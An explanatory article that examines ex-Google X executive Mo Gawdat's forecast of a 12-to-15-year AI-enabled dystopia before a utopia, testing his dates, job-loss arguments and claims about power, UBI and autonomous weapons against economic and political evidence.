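# Mo Gawdat's forecast of a short-term AI dystopia before utopia

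## What Gawdat predicted, and when

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian-born technology executive and author who was formerly chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for its most speculative projects. In August 2025 he forecast that people would use artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years, and that a world of abundance could follow. He made the forecast in a conversation with the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, released as an episode of Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025).

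According to *Meet Mo*, the biography on his website, Mo Gawdat spent 30 years in technology before making happiness his main subject, a change he links to the death of his son Ali in 2014. When he published *Scary Smart*, a guide to living alongside machines far more intelligent than people, in 2021, he still thought that people could change the course of AI. By August 2025 he no longer thought so, and told Bartlett that a "short-term dystopia" was coming and that there was "no escaping" it.

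When Bartlett called the next 12 years an AI dystopia, Gawdat corrected him, saying it would be a human dystopia with AI as the tool. He argues that every technology magnifies what people can already do, as a car magnifies walking, and that AI is arriving when the people in charge of it have bad values.

When Bartlett asked how long the dystopia would last, Gawdat said he counted it "exactly as 12 to 15 years". He said he had seen signs of it in 2024, expected more in 2026, and expected "a clear slip" in 2027. Counting from 2027, the dystopia would end between 2039 and 2042.

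Gawdat defined a dystopia as adverse circumstances that might escalate beyond our control, which would describe many years of the last century. Bartlett then read out a stricter definition he had got from an AI, a terrible society where people live under fear, control or suffering, and Gawdat accepted that too. Gawdat named no event or statistic that would show whether his forecast had come true, so anyone checking it at the end of 2027 will first have to choose a definition.

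### The seven things he expects AI to redefine

Gawdat sums up the content of the dystopia in an acronym, FACE RIPs:

- Freedom: surveillance and forced compliance leave people with less of it.
- Accountability: nobody can make politicians, or the developers of AI, answer for what they do.
- Human connection and equality: people relate to each other differently, and differences in intelligence between them stop mattering.
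- Economics: machines do the work, and most people live on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone.
- Reality: people find it harder to tell what is true.
- Innovation and business: a tiny team with AI can build what once took hundreds of developers, while the owners of the AI platforms keep most of the money.
- Power: it gathers in a few hands, but cheap weapons such as drones also spread it more widely, and those at the top respond with oppression.

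Bartlett wanted to get through the whole acronym, but the two of them never did. Connection and reality got the least attention.

Gawdat thinks technology has already harmed human connection, because social media companies promised to connect people and often made them lonelier. He also thinks people should take refuge in connection. He told Bartlett that the workers who relate best to others will keep their jobs longest, and that no skill will be worth more over the next ten years. He applied the same reasoning to romance in *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, an interview with Geoff Nielson for Digital Disruption, from the research firm Info-Tech. As AI starts to stand in for love, he said, people who go out and meet others will become more attractive. This thinking also led to Emma.love. He hopes that if AI systems learn from it how people love, they will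 not turn people against each other once they are in charge.

Gawdat bases his prediction of equality on IQ arithmetic. He estimates that he "borrows" 50 to 80 IQ points when he works with AI. If everyone could borrow 4,000 in three years, he argues, an average person would have 4,100 points and a cleverer one 4,130, and the difference would no longer matter. These numbers can't be taken literally, because IQ measures how a person compares with other people and a score of 4,000 is meaningless. The argument also requires everyone to have equally good AI, but Gawdat himself expects a few platform owners to control it. He ends up predicting equality for everyone except the owners, saying that all of us outside the top 1% will become peasants.

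He said more about reality to Nielson, arguing that the skill AI acquired most in its early years was manipulating minds through social media. A person who believes the earth is flat, for example, sees a feed in which everyone agrees. He says chatbots make this worse because ChatGPT gives one answer and presents it as the truth, whereas a Google search gave people many links and left them to decide. He regards deepfakes, the fake videos and voices AI can produce, as merely the flamboyant example.

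Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, an article about the Bartlett interview, cited a finding by the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs that crypto scams had risen 456% in a year because of deepfake technology. This is evidence of real harm from fraud, but it doesn't support the broader claim that people in general are losing the ability to tell what is true.

In a thought experiment about reality, Gawdat suggested that if UBI became too expensive, governments could put people in rooms of one metre by three, sedate them for 23 hours a day and let them live whole lives through a headset. He called this the most humane way of handling UBI, provided nobody forced people into it. He did not say when it might happen.

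### How the dates fit together

The time spans Gawdat gave in the two interviews are not all consistent. The Info-Tech interview is undated, but he mentions tariffs as recent news, which suggests the spring of 2025. The dates in the table use 2025 as the starting year unless he named another.

| Interview | What Gawdat said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| The Diary of a CEO | The dystopia is the next 12 to 15 years and has already started | Ends 2037 to 2040 |
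| The Diary of a CEO | The slope begins in 2027, and the dystopia lasts 12 to 15 years | Ends 2039 to 2042 |
| The Diary of a CEO | Total utopia in 10 to 15 years | Begins 2035 to 2040 |
| Digital Disruption | Leaders hand over to AI in 12 to 15 years | 2037 to 2040 |
| Digital Disruption | Leaders hand over to AI in 5 to 7 years, 12 at most | 2030 to 2032, or 2037 at the latest |

If the dystopia starts in 2027, the possible dates for its end and for the start of the utopia overlap only in 2039 and 2040. On the other dates Gawdat gives, the utopia would begin before the dystopia ended. The dates fit much better if the count starts in 2025, which may be what he meant. In that case, 2027 is only the year in which things get visibly worse, and the usual summary of the forecast, 12 to 15 years from 2027, puts the end of the dystopia about two years too late.

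When Bartlett asked why he had chosen those dates, Gawdat replied that the biggest lenders profit most from war, that the world spent $2.71 trillion on war in 2024, and that armies fight partly to use up old weapons so that they can buy new ones. His answer included no calculation that leads to 2027 or to a period of 12 or 15 years.

In the Info-Tech interview, Gawdat comes closer to giving a reason. He says the dystopia will escalate until the "second dilemma", his name for the point at which competing leaders hand their decisions over to AI completely. His estimate of how long the dystopia will last is therefore a guess about when leaders will do this. As the table shows, he guessed twice in the interview, and the lower ends of the two guesses are seven years apart.

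The forecast is also unclear about whether anyone can prevent the dystopia. Gawdat told Bartlett that there was no escaping it, then said a few minutes later that it was "completely within our hands" to change what AI magnifies, but that humanity lacks the awareness to do so. He gave a better answer when Nielson pressed him on the same point. He said that the dystopia is inevitable because it has already begun, but that people can still affect its "duration and intensity", and that it could turn out to be a blip. He also said that by "inevitable" he meant only that he was convinced, since anyone who claims to know the future is arrogant.

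This makes the forecast coherent, since the 12 to 15 years become what he expects if people carry on as they are. It also makes the forecast very hard to disprove, because a short, mild dystopia would fit it about as well as a long and terrible one.

Gawdat's prediction of utopia is no firmer. Bartlett asked what his life would look like in 30 years, in 2055, and Gawdat answered, "Either Star Trek or Star Wars." By any of the dates Gawdat has given, the dystopia should have ended more than a decade before 2055.

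### The interview and its packaging

One of the best-known lines from the episode, that hell will come before heaven, comes from its title. Gawdat never says it in the interview. The title also includes only the upper end of his range, 15 years.

The claim that all jobs will be gone by 2037 comes from the programme notes, in which the producers of The Diary of a CEO listed it among the things Gawdat explains. He never mentions 2037. Someone may have added 12 years to 2025, but he gave the 12 years for the dystopia, not for the end of work. The prediction that all jobs will go has some basis, since he says at one point that robots and AI will do everything and "humans will have no jobs". He is much more moderate about particular occupations, saying that 10 to 50% of workers in some fields will lose their jobs and that plumbing will last another five to ten years. The producers also wrote that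 AI would cause "global collapse", whereas in the conversation Gawdat expects capitalism to collapse.

Gizmodo's headline described a 15-year dystopia starting in 2027, but the article gave Gawdat's full range of 12 to 15 years and quoted his remark that changing course is within our hands.

### Later versions

Gawdat probably gave Nielson the Info-Tech interview in the spring, so it is doubtful that he was softening his forecast after the fuss in August. If that date is right, he allowed for a short dystopia before he said "no escaping".

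Gawdat was still talking about 2027 in September 2026, when he spoke at an Info-Tech conference in Barcelona. In *Mo Gawdat*, an article for the Greek site Techblog, Βλαχάκης (Vlachakis, 2026) reported Gawdat's prediction that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. Gawdat expected an explosion of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, within a few months or a year at most. He thought the most important development was teams of 20 or even 1,000 agents that work on one problem for days or weeks, including how to improve AI itself.

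He conceded in the same talk that jobs were not disappearing as fast as the headlines suggested, and that real uses of agents in business were still rare. He said this was because people in the field are about a year ahead of everyone else, while the public waits for products that make the new abilities easy to use. This claim is more specific than anything he told Bartlett about 2027, and readers can check it sooner. It is also a different claim, because a world can become unrecognisable without becoming a dystopia.

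Gawdat's next book, *Alive*, should contain the fullest version of the forecast. He has been writing it with "Trixie", an AI character he created from several language models. The book has been delayed from 15 October 2026, the date listed by the Portobello Bookshop, to 25 February 2027, the date now listed by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Its subtitle has also changed, from *A Human's Guide to Living in the World of AI* to *A Human's Survival Guide in the Age of AI*.

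The Australian shop Booktopia lists three parts in Gawdat's *Alive* (2027). The first covers how AI got here, the second the "short term hard times", in which AI redefines seven pillars of life (presumably the FACE RIPs), and the third a future utopia. According to the description on the Swedish site, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable, but "a dystopian future is not". This is more hopeful than he was with Bartlett, and close to the opposite of "no escaping". But it is sales copy, and publishers have a reason to make a survival guide sound hopeful, so it is weak evidence that Gawdat has changed his mind.

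### His dates for AGI

Gawdat has also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that does most or all tasks better than people do, will arrive. He told Bartlett that in 2023 he had predicted it for 2027 and that he now expected it in "2026, latest". Later in the same conversation, he said he had always predicted 2025 or 2026. He then said that for him, AGI had already happened, because AI was smarter than he was at everything he could do.

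These statements use "AGI" in at least two senses. AI that beats Mo Gawdat at everything he does is a lower bar than AI that is better than all humans at everything "including being a CEO", which is how he described AGI elsewhere in the interview. Only he can say when AI has passed the lower bar. He has since retreated on the higher one, and in 2026 he moved his latest date to the end of 2027, roughly where he started in 2023.

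Other forecasters have moved the opposite way. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This is close to Gawdat's higher bar and has the same deadline, so some of the most aggressive forecasters in the field give the event he dates roughly even odds.

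The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

None of these are forecasts of a dystopia, and Gawdat's dystopia doesn't need AGI to begin, since it starts with people misusing the AI they have. Ending it would take more advanced AI, because leaders would have to find AI so superior that overruling it seems too risky. If the AI Futures Project is right, the pressure to defer to AI could build well before 2039, and Gawdat's guess of 5 to 7 years looks better than his guess of 12 to 15. Erdil's forecast puts full automation around the time Gawdat expects the dystopia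 to be ending.

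## Will AI remove jobs faster than new ones appear?

Gawdat expects AI to take jobs in two stages and then to undermine an economy that depends on people having wages to spend. He made most of this argument in his interview with Bartlett (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

### From fewer workers to fewer customers

Gawdat calls the first stage augmented intelligence. People still do their jobs, but AI helps them do more work, so employers need fewer people. In the second stage, which he calls machine mastery, AI does the whole job.

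Gawdat gave Bartlett two examples of the first stage. Emma.love, his relationship startup, has three people and a lot of AIs, and he said it would once have needed 350 developers. His other example was a call centre that needs 1,800 agents instead of 2,000 because AI handles the first part of each enquiry. He admitted he was making those numbers up.

Gawdat expects office work to go first, because office workers mostly produce words and designs, and AI can already produce both. He thinks robots need another four or five years to become as good at manual work as AI now is at mental work, and that manufacturers will then take a long time to build enough of them. Bartlett said Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, had told him to train as a plumber. Gawdat agreed that this was good advice "for a while".

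People who lose their wages buy less, and the companies that used to sell to them then need fewer workers too. In June 2026 Gawdat said that 30% of jobs in some sectors would be gone by 2028, and that this downward spiral would start once AI had displaced 10 to 20% of workers. He expects the middle class to disappear, since an AI that can replace a chief executive can replace anyone on a salary.

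The last step is the end of capitalism. Gawdat thinks capitalism depends on labour arbitrage, by which he means paying a worker a dollar for something and selling it for two. If nobody works, there is no labour to buy cheaply.

No prominent economist seems to have answered Gawdat by name. Bartlett raised several objections in the interview, and Gawdat recounted another from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The other objections below are general arguments about automation that also apply to his forecast.

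### Cheaper work can mean more work

Bartlett's best objection was that AI could lead to far more programs being written, even with fewer developers working on each one. He compared software to coal, an example known as the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because engines had become cheap enough to run for many more purposes.

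Whether this saves jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payrolls, also notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment depending on this elasticity.

Suppose AI makes every worker in a trade four times as productive and prices fall to a quarter. If the elasticity of demand is e, customers buy 4^e times as much. The trade then needs 4^e ÷ 4, or 4^(e-1), times as many workers as before.

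| Elasticity (e) | Amount sold | Workers needed, if there were 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 50 |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 200 |

A larger productivity gain makes the effect on jobs larger but doesn't change its direction. Going from 350 developers to three multiplies productivity by about 117. That would remove 91% of the jobs if the elasticity were 0.5, but would increase the number of jobs to almost eleven times the original if it were 1.5.

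The illustration assumes that customers get the whole benefit as lower prices. Gawdat expects the owners of AI platforms to keep most of the money. If they kept all of it, prices wouldn't fall, customers would buy no more, and 75 of the 100 workers would lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. This argument is a stronger reply to Bartlett than Gawdat's own, which was to challenge him to name a job that no AI or robot could do.

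Emma.love supports Bartlett's side better than Gawdat's. Gawdat said he and his partner were building it because they could, not for the money, and that building things no longer takes much money. They would have been unlikely to hire 350 developers for such a project. Without AI, the company probably wouldn't exist, so AI has created three jobs there and removed none.

Economists have had similar experiences in their own profession. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis at the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time. But Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the same council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. These are anecdotes,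 but they show how a large gain in productivity can come with either fewer jobs or more.

The Jevons paradox protects workers only during augmented intelligence. Under machine mastery, meeting extra demand takes more machines but no more people. So the effect on employment depends a lot on how soon AI can do whole jobs.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is probably the best available measure of how well AI can do paid remote work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, though newer models do much better.

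As long as AI fails at some projects, a client who doesn't know which ones needs a person to check them all. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because somebody has already decided what needs doing. Even so, AI could plausibly master self-contained computer work well before Gawdat's 12 to 15 years are up.

### Where new jobs could come from

When Bartlett suggested that technology would create new jobs, Gawdat called that "absolute crap", though he said he wasn't sure about anything. Bartlett gave his girlfriend's breathwork retreats as an example of work that people would still want other people to do. Gawdat accepted the example but asked how many such jobs there were compared with accounting jobs, and who paid for the retreats. Her customers earn salaries, and some of them are probably accountants.

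Work that relies on human connection can't absorb everyone if its customers have lost their incomes. This is less of a problem for work that governments pay for, such as in schools and care homes, because it doesn't need customers with salaries. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser Gene Sperling, who wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

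Gawdat's challenge to name a new job is less persuasive, because people have rarely been able to name new jobs before they appeared. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues compared eight decades of US job titles and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that didn't exist in 1940. They also found that job losses from automation had grown over the past four decades, while job gains from technology that helps workers had not. New work can therefore appear on a large scale, but it may not keep pace with the losses.

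New jobs for people can also include work that machines could do. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, even if AI could do that work better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It protects employment better than it protects pay, since nobody will pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If AI became cheap enough, there might be plenty of jobs that pay too little to live on.

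By Gawdat's account, XPRIZE Foundation founder Diamandis and some friends said that Americans were resilient and would become entrepreneurs. Gawdat asked whether they really expected this of a truck driver who loses his job to an autonomous truck, or of a single mother with three jobs. He is right that they would struggle. But he also claims that starting a business now takes hardly any money, and if so, some people will find it easier to start one, though they would still need customers.

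Employers are more hopeful about jobs than Gawdat is, but they share his doubts about how easily people can move between jobs. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in total. These employers expect economic, demographic and technological changes to create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million by 2032. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), puts the figures for AI alone at about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. The unrounded figures give a net gain of only 0.4 million.

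The employers expect the largest gains in farm work, construction and nursing, and the largest losses among cashiers and clerks. A clerk can't easily become a nurse, and of the jobs most similar to a declining one, 44% are declining too. The employers also think that 14 in every 100 workers will need training by 2032 and probably not get it. They are large companies with no special insight into how good AI will be in five years, but they decide whom to hire, and as a group they aren't planning for anything like the end of work.

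### Profits without workers

Gawdat anticipated the objection that products also need raw materials and factories. He said these also come from labour, since workers mine the materials and make the machines, and somebody takes a margin on their work at each stage. This resembles the labour theory of value, which most economists have long rejected.

Wages are only one source of the gap between what a product costs and what it sells for. A landlord in central London charges for a location that nobody built. A patent owner can charge more because nobody else may sell the product. Investors also expect a return for waiting years to get their money back and for the risk of losing it. A warehouse run entirely by robots could make a profit for any of these reasons.

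Gawdat's own forecast assumes that not all profit comes from labour arbitrage. He told Bartlett that investments in AI would make somebody a trillionaire before 2030, and he expects platform owners to keep getting richer as they employ fewer people. If all profit came from labour arbitrage, they would be getting poorer. He describes a bad outcome in which most people lose the wages that gave them a share of what the economy produces, but profits and capitalism survive.

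The spending spiral is a separate and better argument. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year with an AI that costs $10,000. The $40,000 saved goes to customers as lower prices or to the owners as profit. Total spending falls if they spend less of it than the worker did. This is likely when the money goes to the rich, who save more of any extra income.

Savings can also pay for investment, which employs people. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that massive investment in AI helped US manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. Gawdat's spiral would happen only if this kind of investment fell short and governments did too little about it.

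No known level of unemployment makes such a spiral unstoppable. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, at the lower end of Gawdat's range for displacement. Both times, government spending and low interest rates helped bring it down. But employers wanted those workers back. If AI could do their jobs for less, some of the extra spending would pay for more AI instead.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found some evidence for the first part of the spiral. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most affected by AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7% lower, but there was no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million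 workers, or about $4,800 each.

That matters to the workers concerned, but it's only about 0.2% of everything US employees earn, far too little to cause a collapse in spending. The losses were concentrated among the lowest earners, with no significant effect at the top, whereas Gawdat expects everyone below the top 1% to end up in the same position.

Gawdat also described a way to avoid the spiral. Employers could keep all their staff, let AI do 60% of the work and have people work ten-hour weeks, so that everyone could keep buying things. Bartlett objected that the most ruthless competitors would win. Gawdat replied that countries have cooperated before, to limit nuclear weapons and to run the physics laboratory CERN. But a few governments monitoring each other's missiles have a much easier task than millions of companies promising not to cut staff.

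### What has happened to jobs so far

Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI have seen the clearest change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

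Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and it's concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them.

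Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by 6% overall, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This fits Gawdat's remark that the best people in any job will last longest, if experience is taken as a measure of skill. According to EconoTimes, the former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff will come from if junior jobs disappear.

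It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They also found no matching change in base pay, which conflicts with Edlich and Slok's finding that the effect was in wages and not in jobs.

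Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in the monthly US household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This result and the payroll study could both be right if graduates who can't get the jobs they trained for are taking others. They would then count as employed, but many would be worse off.

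The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for a broader change by tracking how the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release. If AI is automating the most exposed jobs at scale, those jobs should be losing workers. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers reported that the labour market had been broadly stable over the first 33 months. EconoTimes reported that their update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

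White-collar jobs as a whole do look weak. Irwin and Brown report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer of them than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This fits Gawdat's expectation that white-collar jobs will go first. But the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Even if AI explained the whole shortfall, that would be about 1% of US jobs, a tenth of the lower figure Gawdat gave for the start of the spiral.

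The latest national figures are mixed. Rainey reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The largest loss he lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, not in the office work that Gawdat expects to go first. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Prices rose by 3.7% over the year and hourly wages by 3%, so workers can buy less. But if customers were running out of money in the way Gawdat describes, that would normally put downward pressure on prices.

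## Will AI concentrate power and reduce freedom?

Gawdat bases his political argument on the idea that intelligence has no "polarity", so AI does good or harm depending on what people use it for. He told Nielson on Digital Disruption that most AI investment goes into what he calls killing, spying, gambling and selling. If he is right, AI will magnify those activities first.

Gawdat gave no figures for that investment, and his categories are loose enough to cover almost any business. A tool can be neutral between good and evil and still help some people more than others. A car helps almost anyone travel faster, but face recognition is useful mainly to whoever owns the cameras. So the effect of AI on freedom depends partly on whose abilities it magnifies most, not only on people's values.

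### Platform owners and cheap drones

Gawdat thinks AI will concentrate power and spread it at the same time. He explained the concentration to Bartlett on The Diary of a CEO with a short history of tools. With only a spear, the best hunter in a tribe could feed everyone for a few more days. The best farmer could feed them for a season, because crops in the soil mostly grew on their own, and the best industrialist had factories and became a millionaire. Gawdat calls AI the "digital soil". It belongs to the handful of companies that have the models and the computers to run them.

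He argues that these companies and their governments can't slow down because each would lose its position if a rival got ahead. He calls this race the first dilemma, and compares it to the atomic bomb, which the United States built because it feared that Germany was building one. Gawdat says Trixie told him that the Germans had stopped after about three and a half months. In fact, they worked towards a bomb from 1939 until 1942, and nobody in Washington knew that the fear was out of date until American investigators found proof in late 1944 that the Germans had failed. Governments that can't see inside a rival's data centres have the same problem today, and better values alone wouldn't solve it.

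The evidence for Gawdat's claim that a few owners will control AI is mixed. Bartlett quoted figures showing that ChatGPT accounted for about 80% of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites. But Gawdat brought up DeepSeek, a Chinese model that people can download and run offline, and he said it did the same work for a thirtieth of the cost. He also thought several companies might reach AGI within months of each other. Free models reduce the owners' control, but running thousands of copies still takes a lot of expensive computing power.

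Gawdat illustrates the spread of power with the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has used $3,000 drones to attack American warships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions. Because such weapons could come from anywhere, he expects the powerful to respond with surveillance and force. But cheap weapons help the strong too. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, reports that Russia has also turned to large numbers of cheap weapons, and that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025, more than twice as much as Ukraine.

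Bartlett has argued that cheap defences will follow cheap weapons. Ukraine already uses interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars each to bring down Russian attack drones costing many times more, and the British defence ministry says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. Such defences should make warships and power stations safer, but they would do little for protesters facing their own government's drones, because the government would own the defences too.

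### Surveillance and accountability

Gawdat's examples of lost freedom are weak. He told Bartlett that his bank stops his account about every six weeks to ask for another document, which he attributes to his ethnicity. This may well be discrimination, but it isn't evidence about AI, since banks treated customers this way long before they had it. In his other example, which involves no government, an AI agent that books flights might choose British Airways over Emirates because somebody earns more from the sale, and the traveller would never find out.

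Gizmodo offered stronger examples: China's mass surveillance, and the US government's use of AI to monitor the social media accounts of immigrants and travellers. There is also good evidence from China that rulers buy more surveillance when they feel threatened. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest, and that these purchases then helped to suppress later protests. That is the sequence Gawdat describes, although China was already authoritarian before it had this technology.

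Freedom is declining in many other countries. The Swedish V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, found in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that internet freedom had fallen for the fifteenth year in a row. It had declined in 28 of 72 countries and improved in 17.

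Neither dataset separates the effect of AI from other causes. V-Dem traces the present wave of autocracy back about 25 years, so AI can't have started it. But the figures support Gawdat's more modest point that AI is arriving at a bad time, when many governments are already taking away freedoms and could use AI to take away more.

Gawdat goes too far when he says that nobody can hold the powerful to account. Two of his examples were Donald Trump's imposition of tariffs without consulting Congress and the US government's refusal to release the Epstein files. In November 2025 Congress passed a law ordering the release of the files. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not allow him to impose tariffs. Trump soon brought in new tariffs under a different law, so accountability was slow and incomplete, but it existed. Gawdat must believe in it to some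 extent himself, since he asks listeners to pressure their governments.

### Would a UBI last?

Gawdat expects governments to fund a universal basic income by taxing the people who own the AI and the robots. He fears that these owners will see everyone else as a cost, since they no longer produce anything, and will pay them less and less, and perhaps eventually nothing. He compares this with *Elysium*, a 2013 film in which the rich have left a ruined Earth for a luxurious space station. His own scenario is worse in one respect, because the people on Earth in the film still work in factories for the rich and could at least go on strike.

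He also said that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called people who consume without producing "the eaters". There is no reliable record of Kissinger saying this. The Nazis did use the phrase "useless eaters" for disabled people, whom they murdered in large numbers, so the fear has a precedent.

Pensions are probably the best evidence on the other side. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their payments. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson found that even Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had limited success in shrinking welfare, partly because so many voters depended on it. Thatcher did manage to link the basic state pension to prices instead of wages, so it gradually fell behind earnings. But people who had never had a job wouldn't feel they had earned their payments, as pensioners do, and they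 wouldn't have the support pensioners get from workers who expect to retire one day.

Alaska's dividend is closer to a UBI. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly share of its oil wealth. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the state oil fund's earnings on government. The dividend has survived, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016, and it was $1,000 in 2025. Iran started paying nearly everyone a monthly sum in 2010, then left the amount unchanged for years while prices rose. Governments seem more likely to let a UBI lose value slowly than to cut it after three weeks, which is what Gawdat imagined. The slow loss would eventually do just as much harm to people with no other income.

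In all these places, most voters or their families depended on work, and the economy depended on their labor. Kuwait is a better test, because oil pays for most of its budget and the state needs little tax from its citizens. It still gives them generous subsidies and public jobs. But the emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the foreigners who do most of the private-sector work get few of the benefits. Rulers who don't need people's work may therefore keep paying them while taking away their say in government, or pay only the people they count as citizens.

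Gawdat thinks China would handle this better than the United States, because he believes it puts the prosperity of every citizen above that of capitalists. If robots took all the jobs, he expects China would pay a UBI. China has shown little sign of this so far. Xi Jinping warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that supports lazy people, and older people in rural China typically get a state pension of around $30 a month.

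### Autonomous weapons

A government that doesn't need its people's work still needs soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would remove that check. In June 2026 Gawdat ranked these weapons as a greater risk than job loss. He had already told Bartlett that governments might use them to oppress people they couldn't feed.

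He and Bartlett also agreed that leaders would start more wars if they could send machines instead of soldiers, because voters object much less to losing machines. Bartlett mentioned that companies making these weapons say they save soldiers' lives. Gawdat answered that they save the lives of one side's soldiers and make it easier to kill people on the other. The argument about voters applies best to democracies. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so the deaths of its own soldiers evidently haven't restrained its leaders much.

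Gawdat told Nielson that autonomous killing had already happened in the Middle East in 2024. The best-known evidence concerns AI that recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is right, people still approved the targets, although their approval was close to a formality. The drones that SIPRI describes in Ukraine are uncrewed but not necessarily autonomous, because people fly many of them by remote control.

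War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. There is no comparable count of attacks by autonomous weapons, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI. AI probably explains very little of it, since many of these conflicts are civil wars fought mainly with older weapons.

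### Do wars serve lenders?

Gawdat claimed that lenders profit from wars and that wars use up old weapons. As support, he told Bartlett that weapons lose their value over 10 to 30 years and that the current US arsenal cost $24 to 26 trillion, an estimate he made with Trixie.

That estimate is almost certainly far too high. According to SIPRI, the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025. At that rate, $25 trillion would cover 26 years of all US military spending, including wages, pensions and fuel. Militaries also replace weapons they have never used. In 2025 the United States put $9.9 billion into the Columbia-class submarine, which will replace submarines that have never fired a nuclear missile in war.

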